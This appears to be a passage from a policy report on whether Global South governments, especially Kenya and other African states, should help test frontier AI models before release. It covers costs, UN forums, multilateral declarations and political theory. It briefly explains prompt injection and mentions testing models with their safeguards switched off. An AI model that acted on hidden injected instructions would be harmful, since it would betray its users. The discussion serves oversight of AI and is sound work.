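Kenya's known technical contribution is reviewing and task-writing for the joint tests in several languages. There is no public evidence that it has tested an unreleased model, through the Network or separately. No known document gives it a mandate to represent the AU in the Network, so the other 54 members cannot count on it to speak for them.

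Thigo's more recent work has been mainly diplomatic. In September 2026 he said Kenya was preparing a declaration on AI safety with countries including Australia and Britain, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026). The idea gained momentum after President William Ruto and France's President Emmanuel Macron discussed AI safety at a summit in Nairobi. Kenya is particularly concerned with protecting children. It could do much of the testing for this without early access, by checking how released chatbots respond to children who write in Kiswahili or Sheng, the slang of young Nairobians.

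About a week later, Kenya signed a declaration with Anthropic on responsible AI and research, according to iAfrica's *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had named Kenya in a threat report days earlier. It is unclear whether the declaration covers any testing. Still, a direct relationship with a developer could eventually be more useful to Kenya than its seat in the Network, because individual companies grant testing access.

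### Institutes elsewhere in Africa

Several African governments have AI institutes, but none is publicly known to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. UNESCO recognised Morocco's international AI centre, attached to Mohammed VI Polytechnic University, in 2023. Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution supports the government's own use of AI. The director of Ethiopia's Artificial Intelligence Institute briefed the AU ministers in April. These bodies could lend engineers to a testing team, although they mainly develop AI or help people use it.

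Eswatini, a kingdom of little more than a million people, has launched a standards centre meant to make Africa less dependent on outside assessments, according to The Standard's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*. Such a centre could set conditions for the AI systems that African governments buy, but it would also need testers to assess a frontier model.

A new African AI council will advise governments on rules, languages and data ownership, according to The Standard's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*. Some researchers have called for an African safety institute or a regional task force under the council. The AU is not known to have opened the safety centre it planned in 2024, and in April 2026 the ministers only told the Commission to "explore" a centre of excellence for AI in general.

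### The argument from capacity

The case against admitting African governments to pre-deployment testing rests on their capacity and doesn't require doubting their motives. Time before a release is short, and a government that can't use it well delays the launch or takes up the developer's attention without producing useful results. A typical AI safety institute had about $10 million in 2024 and Britain's had $65 million, but no African government is known to have a comparable institute or to publish a budget for this work.

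Britain can also hire from a large industry. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that in 2024 its government counted 524 firms selling services for checking AI systems, with more than 12,500 employees. They found no fully published independent audit of a working AI system in sub-Saharan Africa.

Computing power matters too, because a team without enough of it for long test runs might conclude that a dangerous model was safe. If other governments believed that conclusion, the test would be worse than no test at all. No African testing body has published a computing budget to compare with AISI's, but the AU ministers listed computing power and technical expertise among the things Africa lacks.

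The money also has other uses. Nearly half of Africa's people have no electricity, according to Dersso and Habu. The Center for Global Development warned in November 2026, in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, that high public debt leaves many developing countries little room for expensive AI policies. If AISI finds a flaw and OpenAI fixes it, Kenyans benefit without paying, so a finance minister in Nairobi could reasonably decide to leave the testing to Britain.

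This is a strong argument against building a copy of AISI in every African capital, but a weaker one against a small team that does work AISI is unlikely to do, such as checking a model's safeguards in Hausa or its response to a local type of fraud.

### What a small team would cost

A government that wanted to test the safeguards of six models a year in five African languages, using only queries, could start with about 700 prompts, roughly the number in the Network's first multilingual exercise. The figures below are estimates, and all prices are assumed rather than quoted by suppliers.

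| Item | Assumption | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people at an average of $60,000 each, including taxes and benefits | $360,000 |
| Translation | 3,500 translated prompts at $5 each | $17,500 |
| Native-speaking reviewers | Two people read each of 3,500 answers per model, at 12 answers an hour and $15 an hour | $52,500 |
| Use of the models | Five runs of each prompt, at $0.30 an answer including an automated judge | $31,500 |
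| Premises and security | Office, locked-down computers and an outside security check | $100,000 |
| Training and travel | Courses and international meetings | $50,000 |
| Reserve | 20% of the above | $122,300 |
| **Total** | | **$733,800** |

The total is about 7% of a typical institute's budget in 2024 and about 1% of Britain's. Salaries are the least certain item, since people who can do this work can also find jobs abroad. Doubling them would bring the total to nearly $1.2 million.

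Time could be a bigger problem than money. The reviewers would need about 583 hours per model, so ten people reading for six hours a day would take almost two working weeks. If a developer gave outsiders less than a week, the team would have to hire more reviewers or read fewer answers. The automated judge would be faster, but it could miss many of the errors that native speakers caught in the Network's tests.

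A team like this could test whether a model that refuses to help with a scam in English will help in Amharic. It could not measure how well the model can hack, because the safeguards would still be on. The government would need security specialists, simulated targets, much more computing power and a developer willing to switch the safeguards off to do that. Tests for biological weapons would also require scientists with the right expertise and a secure place to work. The capacity argument is therefore much stronger for the dangers that worry Britain and the United States most.

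### Whether skill or money is missing

Gemma Galdon Clavell and Alexandra Magaard wrote their July 2026 paper for the Eticas Foundation, the nonprofit arm of a company that sells AI audits. They counted fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of working AI systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia in a decade. By their strictest definition, there were about ten to fifteen. Latin American governments alone have at least 234 documented algorithms.

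Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame a lack of funded demand for audits. In their view, people learn to audit when somebody has to commission and pay for audits, and almost nobody in these regions does. They credit American securities law in the 1930s with creating the modern financial audit industry. They also point to Brazil, where the government set aside less than 0.5% of a $4.25 billion AI plan for oversight and governance.

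Eticas's best evidence is the thirteen light assessments it carried out in sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region between 2022 and 2026, paid for through a German development programme. The systems included a landslide warning tool in Rwanda and a coffee-yield estimator in Uganda. The developers shared code and data willingly, and the assessors found problems worth fixing in every system. Eticas reports that the work was cheap but gives no prices.

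The assessments show that outsiders can evaluate AI in African conditions when someone pays. They are weaker evidence that funding would produce African evaluators, because Eticas, which has long experience, led the work. Eticas also has a commercial interest in the paper's main recommendation, that funders should require independent evaluation. The number of published audits could reflect a shortage of skill as well as a shortage of demand. Galdon Clavell and Magaard themselves call state capacity "the binding constraint" when they discuss whether institutions can act on an AI system's output.

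Still, their explanation fits the Network's record better than poverty alone does. Kenya has had its seat since 2024 without publicly committing to fund an institute. Its government could afford a team of the kind costed above but has had little reason to pay for one.

### From deployed systems to frontier models

The skills needed for these audits only partly carry over to pre-deployment testing. In one Latin American country, Eticas examined a model that scored children's risk of harm. Its main accuracy measure was 0.94 out of 1, yet at the threshold that triggered an alert, it missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. An auditor can find this with statistics and records of what happened to the children. Those records don't exist for an unreleased model, and testing whether it can hack into a bank takes security skills that a good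 statistician may not have.

Some of the work is closer to what AISI does. The assessors of a chatbot that gives farming advice in Kenya and India examined whether users could manipulate it through their prompts. They found no structured defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads. A team that learned to test for this could apply much of the same knowledge to a frontier model.

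Galdon Clavell and Magaard would prefer evaluators to work on the farming chatbot. They argue that frontier model testing happens as far as possible from where AI affects people, and that most useful audits need data on outcomes more than access to a model's weights. They are probably right for a ministry that can fund only one team, because an error in a benefits system can leave people without food within a month, and no institute in London will look for it.

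The argument about demand applies to frontier testing better than the skills do. A government has some reason to audit a welfare system it runs, but the benefits of testing GPT-6 Astra are spread across the world, so each government can leave others to pay for it. Demand for frontier testing is therefore likely to be even weaker than demand for welfare audits.

But the remedy they propose is harder to apply to frontier models. A development bank can insist on an audit before it pays for a hospital's AI system, but it does not pay to train frontier models, so it cannot set the same condition for their developers. It has more influence over services built on those models. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership for health, education and economic programmes in poorer countries, partly as credits for using Anthropic's models. Just 1% of that sum would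 fund the small team for more than two years, although a team paid by Anthropic would need strong guarantees of independence.

### Does lack of access keep capacity low?

Lack of access is probably not the main reason African testing teams are uncommon. Anyone can study a search engine or a social media site from anywhere in the world, but open access has not spread this research evenly. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviewed 176 academic papers of this kind and found that they concentrated on Western Europe, North America and data in English. However, many of these papers covered social problems that need different skills from safety testing.

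An African team could use an open-weight model today to practise nearly every technique that AISI uses. India's institute could do the same but is not known to have published such tests, and lack of access to unreleased models cannot be the reason.

Access matters more once a team has skills and money. Amnesty International had both when it tried to audit an algorithm used for welfare decisions in the Indian state of Telangana, but it could not access the system and published its method and human rights findings instead. Frontier testers face similar limits. Practice on open-weight models will not show a team in Nairobi the hidden reasoning of an unreleased OpenAI model, or teach it how to get answers from the developer in the week before a launch.

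Lack of access may also hold back funding. A minister has little reason to pay for a team whose findings will arrive too late to affect the developer's release decision, and developers have little reason to share an unreleased model with a government that has no team. Britain avoided this problem by funding its institute first, and the institute was testing unreleased models within about three months. But Britain could expect companies to cooperate, partly because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. An African government that paid first would run a much greater risk of getting no access in return.

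## The demands made at the United Nations in 2026

At the UN General Assembly's annual gathering in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, gave those figures in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Several leaders from the Global South complained that a few countries and companies were writing the rules, but they disagreed about what the rules should be, and hardly any asked to test a model before its release. Two declarations that autumn, one led by Norway and Finland and the other by France, did call for outside testing, though neither is known to promise any excluded government a model to test.

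### What the UN bodies can do

No UN body that deals with AI is known to have tested an unreleased model, and only the Security Council has legal powers it might, in theory, use to obtain one.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does the most technical work. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (August 2025) sets out its duties. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*, the Panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and their main task is to review existing research in one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year. The Panel can therefore tell governments what AISI has found in a model, but that task does not include running its own tests. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report* (2026) finds that the AI divide is about the capacity to influence AI's development as well as access to AI.

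Governments discuss the Panel's findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and meets next in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. About 170 countries took part in the first meeting, and UN secretary-general António Guterres said 111 of them had never joined any discussion on AI before, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The Dialogue is far more representative than the ten-member Network, but it is a two-day meeting with no testers of its own.

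Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, and Rebecca Finlay, who runs the nonprofit Partnership on AI, led the Dialogue's work on safety. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they argued that developers should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. Few ministers from the Global South have been as clear about pre-deployment testing as Bogantes Zamora, although she did not ask for Costa Rica to do any of the testing. They also wanted a trust fund to help poorer governments attend such talks. Civil society groups had gone to Geneva with a broader demand for a "Global South-led AI paradigm", set out in the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026).

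Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, so developing countries can easily outvote the United States, but the Assembly's resolutions on subjects like AI are only recommendations. The Security Council can give governments binding orders on matters of international peace and security, and in theory it could order the United States to open its companies' models to inspectors. The United States would veto such an order, and Britain, China, France and Russia could also veto it.

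### What governments asked for in September

The Democratic Republic of Congo complained most directly about rule-making. At a Security Council session on AI on 23 September, its foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said developing countries should not simply receive norms they had little part in creating. She said they "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users", according to a Reuters story in Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). The next day Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the General Assembly that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape".

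Both asked for a say in the rules, which does not require access to a model. Uruguay's representative had made a similar point in July on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. The representative said the next divide would increasingly be about "access to the capacity to shape technology".

Other speakers wanted different things, as the speeches collected by Jahangir and Hendrix make clear.

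| Government | Position in September 2026 | Probable consequence for testing |
|---|---|---|
| DR Congo | A part in writing norms, and a fund for building capacity | A say in standards, and perhaps money for local testers |
| Barbados | Rules that every state can shape | A say in standards |
| South Africa | An African role in the rules, and more benefit from its minerals | A say in standards |
| Türkiye | A UN convention on AI | Possible legal duties, but only for countries that ratify it |
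| Pakistan | Slower frontier development, if it does not exclude others | Opposition to using safety as a reason to withhold models |
| Bangladesh | Technology transfer, skills and affordable access | Little direct effect |
| Nigeria | More attention to AI's benefits | Wariness of tests that delay useful models |
| Argentina | No regulation in advance of harm | Opposition to compulsory tests |

India stressed each country's right to develop its own models.

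Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took seriously the calls by American AI executives to slow down, but warned the Security Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He argued that a safety agenda could turn into a strategy of technological exclusion if a few countries set the pace while restrictions held everyone else back. He wanted the decisions to be made in UN forums that are open to every country, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026).

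His warning applies more to restricted release than to testing. In late June, listed American companies could use Mythos 5 to repair their systems, while Pakistani banks could not. Pre-release testing normally delays a model for Americans and Pakistanis alike. It becomes gatekeeping when the testing government also decides who gets the model afterwards, and the United States had done something close to that.

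Nigeria and Argentina disagreed with the others more fundamentally. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged that AI could be used to wage war but also listed what it could do for health, farming and schools. President Javier Milei of Argentina promised limited liability for companies operating AI agents, along with tax incentives. Milei would presumably object to compulsory testing before release even if Argentines ran the tests, because it would regulate AI before any harm had occurred.

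These differences make it hard to say what "the Global South" wants from testing. A standard strict enough for Türkiye might well be too strict for Nigeria, and Argentina might not want one at all. Including all three governments in testing would not settle their disagreement, but it would at least let them discuss it with the people who run the tests.

In Jahangir and Hendrix's round-up, no speaker asks to examine an unreleased model. This is only modest evidence that governments don't want to, since the round-up quotes a few sentences from each speech and a General Assembly address is a poor place to negotiate a technical agreement with OpenAI. It does suggest that testing access was not a priority. A say in the rules is also easier to use than testing access, because a diplomat can argue about standards without a team of security specialists, though their advice would help.

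Congo and South Africa mentioned their minerals, which they could bargain with. Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, but cobalt is used mainly in batteries, so it probably gives Congo more influence over carmakers than over AI companies.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland launched an appeal that dealt with testing directly. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three demands:

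- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation".
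- UN members should explore creating an international institution for AI.

It is unclear who would make the testing mandatory. The signatories addressed that demand to companies, but a company can drop a requirement it sets for itself. Only a government with power over a developer can compel it to test, and most of the signatories have no such power over OpenAI or Anthropic. The main exception is the EU, through its AI Act.

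The phrase "trusted evaluation" matters most to excluded governments, but it is a weaker demand than it may seem. Kenya would have access to an evaluation if AISI sent it a report, more access if it could ask AISI to run a particular test, and still more if Kenyans could query the model themselves. The phrase covers all three, so a government could meet the demand by sending only a report.

The signatories also did not specify who must be able to trust the evaluations. An American or British evaluation may satisfy Canada but not Pakistan. Even a government that trusts AISI's honesty needs to see how it ran a test, since three friendly institutes once got noticeably different scores from the same model on school mathematics. The demand that "qualified evaluators" get sufficient access is similarly unspecific. If being qualified requires experience testing unreleased models, the demand favours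 the two governments that already have it.

On the day of the launch, Finland's list of signatories had leaders or ministers from 20 countries, plus the president of the European Commission. Eleven were from Norway, Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain. The other countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Presidents William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa were the only African signatories, and nobody from Latin America or South Asia had signed.

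A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 signatory countries and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing. The call therefore lacked the signatures of the two governments known to test unreleased models (the United States and Britain) and of the two countries where companies build most of them (the United States and China). Most of the countries asking for compulsory tests could neither carry them out nor order them.

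The absentees did not necessarily all oppose testing. Britain does more of it publicly than anyone. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, may have preferred to lead his own effort, since he said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

According to Gill, 32 states and the Commission had signed by 20 November. Global Issues reports the total but not the names of the new signatories, so it is unclear whether Latin America and South Asia are still unrepresented.

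### The American position

The day after the Stanciuc count, executives from three AI companies briefed the Security Council, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported that the United States rejected international controls on AI at that session, while China called for shared global governance. President Trump dismissed worries about AI's risks as a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". Six days later he hosted technology executives who agreed to a voluntary code of conduct, according to the Al Jazeera story in Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026).

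Trump dismissed the risks, but his government tests frontier models for hacking ability, and earlier that month it had tried to make Britain's testers wait until it had finished. The US government seems to object more to foreigners deciding on the tests than to the tests.

Some of the American objection is reasonable. A UN inspectorate would answer to Russia and China as well as to Barbados, and there is a strong security case against giving an adversary a hacking model with its safeguards off. UN negotiations are slow, and the Panel found that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Despite these problems, many countries could still write a public standard together and have a few testers they trust apply it. China's support for shared governance should not count for too much, since China had not signed the Call.

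Without American cooperation, the other governments have to rely on what companies will agree to voluntarily.

### The Paris declaration

President Emmanuel Macron of France brought governments and companies together in Paris on 9 November. Ten AI companies signed the resulting declaration alongside the governments, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Google. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the first state signatories. All but France had already signed the Call for Control. The first signatories included no government from Africa, Latin America or South Asia, although Kenya and South Africa had backed the Call.

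| | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris declaration, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Norway and Finland | France |
| First signatories | 20 countries and the European Commission | Six countries, ten companies and four civil society bodies |
| Latest known total | 32 states and the Commission, 20 November | 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, 23 November |
| Outside testing | Mandatory before release | Independent evaluation, under national authorities |
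| For other regions | Access to "trusted evaluation" | More comparable and accessible methods and results |
| Means | Company protocols, common standards and perhaps a new institution | A common framework, a public repository and existing networks |

The Paris total was 17 states on 20 November, and Macron put it at 18 three days later. The UN's accounts do not name the states that joined after the first six.

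The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and tools. They singled out hacking, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the loss of human control over AI. They also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results.

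The repository could be more useful to a team in Nairobi or Hyderabad than anything in the Call. The Network left red-teaming out of its best-practice document in July, and good protocols would let a new team practise on open-weight models. But much depends on what counts as "non-sensitive". Like the Network's publications, the repository may contain the least on biological weapons and serious hacking, which are among the dangers the declaration puts first. The commitment to publish also has no deadline, so findings could come out weeks after a model's release, as AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra did.

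The Network's role is to help make methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions". This would improve what non-members receive without making them members, and it is not a promise by the Network. Of the first six state signatories, only Canada and France have their own seats on the Network, while Finland and the Netherlands take part through the EU. The United States has a seat but was not among the first signatories.

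OpenAI's and Anthropic's signatures on the declaration still matter because these companies decide who tests their models. They accepted independent evaluation and oversight by "competent national authorities". Most excluded governments have not set up such an authority, so they cannot yet rely on that wording. A government that set one up could cite the declaration when asking a company for access, but the company could answer that AISI had already done the evaluation.

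### The Bridgetown summit

Two weeks after Paris, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Gill had said beforehand that no negotiated outcome was planned. The United States sent a senior diplomat. At the summit, Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, covering common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. Gill said countries could use the framework to build their own safety institutions, and that it would not be a treaty or regulation.

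Mottley came closer there to asking for testing access than any leader had in September. She wanted all countries to have the chance to develop, test and use AI as they see fit, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

But most of the testing discussed at Bridgetown was not pre-deployment testing. Guterres hoped the summit would strengthen every country's capacity to test whether AI systems work safely in local conditions. The Panel had published a brief the day before on the value of countries testing models in their own languages, and allAfrica reported that models can still be less safe in African languages and Caribbean creoles. Barbados can run such tests on a chatbot that is already on sale, and they would find problems that testers in London miss, though probably too late to affect the launch.

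Participants also proposed regional pools of the processors that run AI models, which would help countries test open-weight models without buying their own computers. Guterres has separately proposed a global fund for AI capacity, which *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (Schoemaker, 2026) values at $3 billion. One percent of that would pay for a year of work by about 40 teams of the kind costed above for African governments. Countries also need some of the money to defend against attacks. Gill, citing the World Bank, said low-income countries have six teams that respond to computer security incidents, compared with 500 in rich countries.

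Mottley also wanted powers over models after their release. Asked whether Barbados should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, she agreed and said it had to be a condition of the sale. A contract could give Barbados that power over systems its government buys, but it would not stop an attacker abroad from using the same model against a Barbadian bank. She agreed that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, which would give the company a reason to test more carefully beforehand.

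Speaking by video, Macron proposed a tougher condition under which companies would have to accept the Paris principles before entering a market. The EU could probably enforce this, but Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, and a company could stop selling there. Small states would need to set the condition together, and the September speeches suggest that Nigeria and Argentina might not join them.

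### The 2027 review

The next formal opportunity at the UN may be the review of the Global Digital Compact, due in 2027. Member states adopted the Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, by consensus in 2024, and it provided for both the Panel and the Dialogue. Emrys Schoemaker, who works on technology at the UN University's Centre for Policy Research, argues that the outcome may depend on an early procedural decision about the review's scope.

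A narrow review would check only progress on the Compact's paragraphs, while a wide one would also examine arrangements governments have set up elsewhere, including the network of safety institutes, Pax Silica and China's new organisation. Schoemaker points out that each of these decides its own membership and gives non-members no standing. In a wide review, Brazil or Nigeria could publicly ask the Network's members how a country joins, which they have never explained in writing. Co-facilitators appointed by the president of the General Assembly will run the process, and the scope may be fixed before the next secretary-general takes office on 1 January.

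Schoemaker works for a UN body and has an interest in a larger role for the UN, but he doesn't want it to build another institution. He suggests peer review, in which governments examine one another's conduct but can't punish it. The UN already reviews human rights this way. Peer review of testing would let other governments question Britain and the United States about which models they test and what they share. Delegations would need enough expertise to ask good questions, so he wants funding for poorer governments to take part. Above all, the governments under review would have to attend, and the United States stayed away from its own human rights review in November 2025.

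## The argument that those affected should have a say

In July 2026, three days before governments met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, two coalitions of civil society groups from developing countries declared that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy". They complained that the Global South supplies much of the labour, minerals, land and energy behind AI without the power to shape it. Two arguments support such complaints. One is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and the other is that the AI industry repeats colonial patterns. Both are good reasons to give excluded governments more information and influence, but much weaker reasons to let every such government test unreleased models.

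### What the coalitions demanded

The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement* (2026) asks the Dialogue to commit to five things:

- An end to "AI extractivism". Developers would follow the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a harm is no excuse for ignoring it.
- "Common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate diplomacy under which rich countries carry more of the cost of a shared problem. Here they would help to pay for AI infrastructure in the South.
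- Action against corporate impunity, including a moratorium on selling or using systems that pose a high risk to human rights, such as remote biometric recognition and autonomous weapons.
- Data rules that respect each country's development needs and give communities rights over the reuse of their data.
- Public computing power for researchers in developing countries, through a "CERN for AI" modelled on the European physics laboratory.

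Both coalitions are networks concerned with digital rights and justice, according to *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026). CIPESA (2026), an African member of the Alliance, republished the full text, which does not mention testing models, either before or after release.

The coalitions' separate submissions come closer. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asks for an independent mechanism to assess high-risk systems before deployment and audit them afterwards. The Global South Alliance's *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) calls for funding for regional testing led by institutions and civil society groups from developing countries. These groups would evaluate AI systems before their local use in welfare, health or policing. A ministry in Lima could have its benefits chatbot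 tested this way long after OpenAI had released the underlying model.

The Global South Alliance is also wary of AI safety, the field that pre-deployment testing belongs to. Its *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (April 2026) urges governments to move beyond a narrow focus on "AI safety" and hypothetical future risks, towards harms that people in the South already experience.

But after the Geneva meeting, both coalitions joined three others in a report that depends on safety testing more than they acknowledge. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) calls on governments to ban or suspend certain AI systems, including those that meaningfully increase the threat from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Enforcing such a ban would require testing models with their safeguards off to find out which ones increase that threat.

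### From being affected to testing a model

In political theory, the affected-interests principle, or all-affected principle, holds that those affected by a decision should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the basic intuition that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because without one they are likely to be at the mercy of forces they can barely control.

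Many scholars credit the modern version of this argument to the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, report that Dahl considered this very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but almost immediately began listing its problems, including that it might give a bigger voice to people who pay more tax. He also quoted a friend in Latin America who said, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections. Robert Goodin later accepted something close to that conclusion, arguing in 2007 that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them.

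Dahl and Goodin had governments in mind. Most of the other contributors to Fung and Gray's book extend the principle to bodies such as companies, as it must be to apply to OpenAI or Anthropic. Fung and Gray take their example from a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms, but none has a say. A California company that releases a model capable of hacking banks is in a similar position to the billionaire.

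Applied to frontier models, the argument could run as follows:

1. People should have some influence over decisions that significantly affect their important interests.
2. A developer, sometimes after hearing from British or American testers, decides whether to release a frontier model and with what safeguards.
3. That decision significantly affects important interests of people in other countries, such as the safety of their savings and hospitals.
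4. Most of these people have little or no influence over it now.
5. Their governments can exercise that influence for them.
6. So their governments should have some influence over release decisions.
7. A government cannot have that influence without testing the model itself.
8. So their governments should have testing access.

Premises 2 to 4 are fairly secure. A model that finds flaws in widely used software puts a bank in Lagos at risk even if nobody in Nigeria has an account with the developer. India has some influence as a large market, but Barbados has almost none.

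Premise 7 is the weakest. Fung and Gray list many ways to influence a decision, including voting, speaking at a council, protesting, and requiring decision-makers to review how their choices affect other people. Most of these require no access to a model. If AISI had to ask other governments, before testing a model, which dangers worried them, and then answer them in writing, those governments would have some influence without querying the model.

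### Being subject to a decision

A rival view, the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to people under a decision's authority. Andrić (2020), in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, distinguishes two versions, one covering people whom a decision legally binds and the other people whom it coerces. An American farm subsidy might ruin a Kenyan farmer without legally binding or coercing her, so only the affected-interests principle would give her a claim to a say.

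The two principles also give different answers about a model that a government never examined:

| Situation | If being affected counts | If only being subject counts |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyans use a foreign chatbot that their government never examined | A say in how the developer and its testers make it safe | A say in Kenyan law, which can restrict the chatbot |
| A criminal abroad uses the model to rob a Kenyan bank | The same claim, even if no Kenyan uses the model | No claim on the developer or its testers |
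| Kenya's government uses the model to decide who gets benefits | A say in the release and in the government's use | A say in the government's use |
| American export rules forbid a Kenyan company to pass the model on | A say in those rules | A say in those rules |

On the subjection view, a state whose people use an unexamined model should rely first on its own laws. It has authority over what companies sell in its territory, and its citizens can demand that it test the product or keep it out. This answer is reasonable for India but less convincing for a small country that a developer could easily abandon, and it doesn't help with an attack from abroad.

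The subjection view can support giving people a say in the laws of states other than their own. Goodin (2024), in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, points out that states often write laws that apply to foreigners abroad, such as laws against counterfeiting the state's currency or planning terrorism. Under the all-subjected principle, those foreigners should have a vote on at least those laws. *Extraterritoriality's Empire* makes a related argument about peoples rather than individual voters. It argues that a law applied abroad violates a people's right to self-determination when it subjects them to rules they have not freely endorsed.

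This argument gives excluded governments a stronger complaint about American export controls than about pre-deployment tests. The United States claims that its controls on re-exporting technology bind foreigners, whereas AISI's tests impose no obligations on anyone in Kenya. Even if the complaint succeeded, Kenya would gain a say in the export rules but no access to an unreleased model.

### What the colonialism critique adds

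Some writers describe the whole relationship as colonial. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias wrote in 2019 of "data colonialism", the appropriation of people's data for profit. Michael Kwet's *Digital Colonialism* (2019) links American technology to a new imperialism in the Global South. Adan and colleagues summarise Abeba Birhane's "algorithmic colonization" (2020) as referring to systems that companies develop elsewhere and deploy in Africa without addressing local needs.

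The oldest part of the charge is extraction. Adan and colleagues apply Couldry and Mejias's idea to a Barcelona-led study of AI and fetal ultrasound. Hospitals in Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Malawi and Uganda supplied the scans, and ten clinicians and researchers from African institutions are listed as co-authors for collecting images. No African institution designed the evaluation or did the analysis. The study ran on a single consumer graphics processor, so hardware was not the obstacle. The July statement similarly describes the work of training AI models as devalued and dehumanising.

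Critics also object to dependence on foreign systems. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, warns in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that these countries may come to rely on outside AI, including systems trained on their own national data. The Global South Alliance fears "vendor lock-in", where a country cannot easily switch suppliers, and "ethics dumping", where companies try out experimental AI in places without rules.

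Countries outside the Global South usually set the standards too. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites a UN count of membership in seven major AI governance initiatives. Only seven of the 193 UN members had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none. When rich countries design the standards and evaluation systems, countries that join later face higher costs to comply and take part.

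The affected-interests argument would apply equally to a country that had contributed nothing to AI and had never been a colony. The colonialism critique adds that people who supplied the data and labour arguably deserve something in return. It also gives a reason to distrust inclusion on someone else's terms, because if the problem is dependence, supervised access to an OpenAI model could deepen it.

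Local capacity is therefore a more likely remedy than a place in AISI's testing programme. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes an African institute with access to enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.

However, colonialism is a poor explanation of who tests unreleased models. Germany and Japan are not publicly known to test them either, and the American order of June 2026 excluded Canadians as well as Kenyans. Canada and Kenya also had similar roles in the Network's joint tests. An American preference for controlling American companies' products explains this pattern better.

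The word "colonial" can also obscure the choices governments have. Colonial powers took territory by force, but Kenya's government can buy from an American or Chinese company, or run an open-weight model itself. Treating every purchase as colonial understates African ministers' role in these decisions and their responsibility when they buy a bad system.

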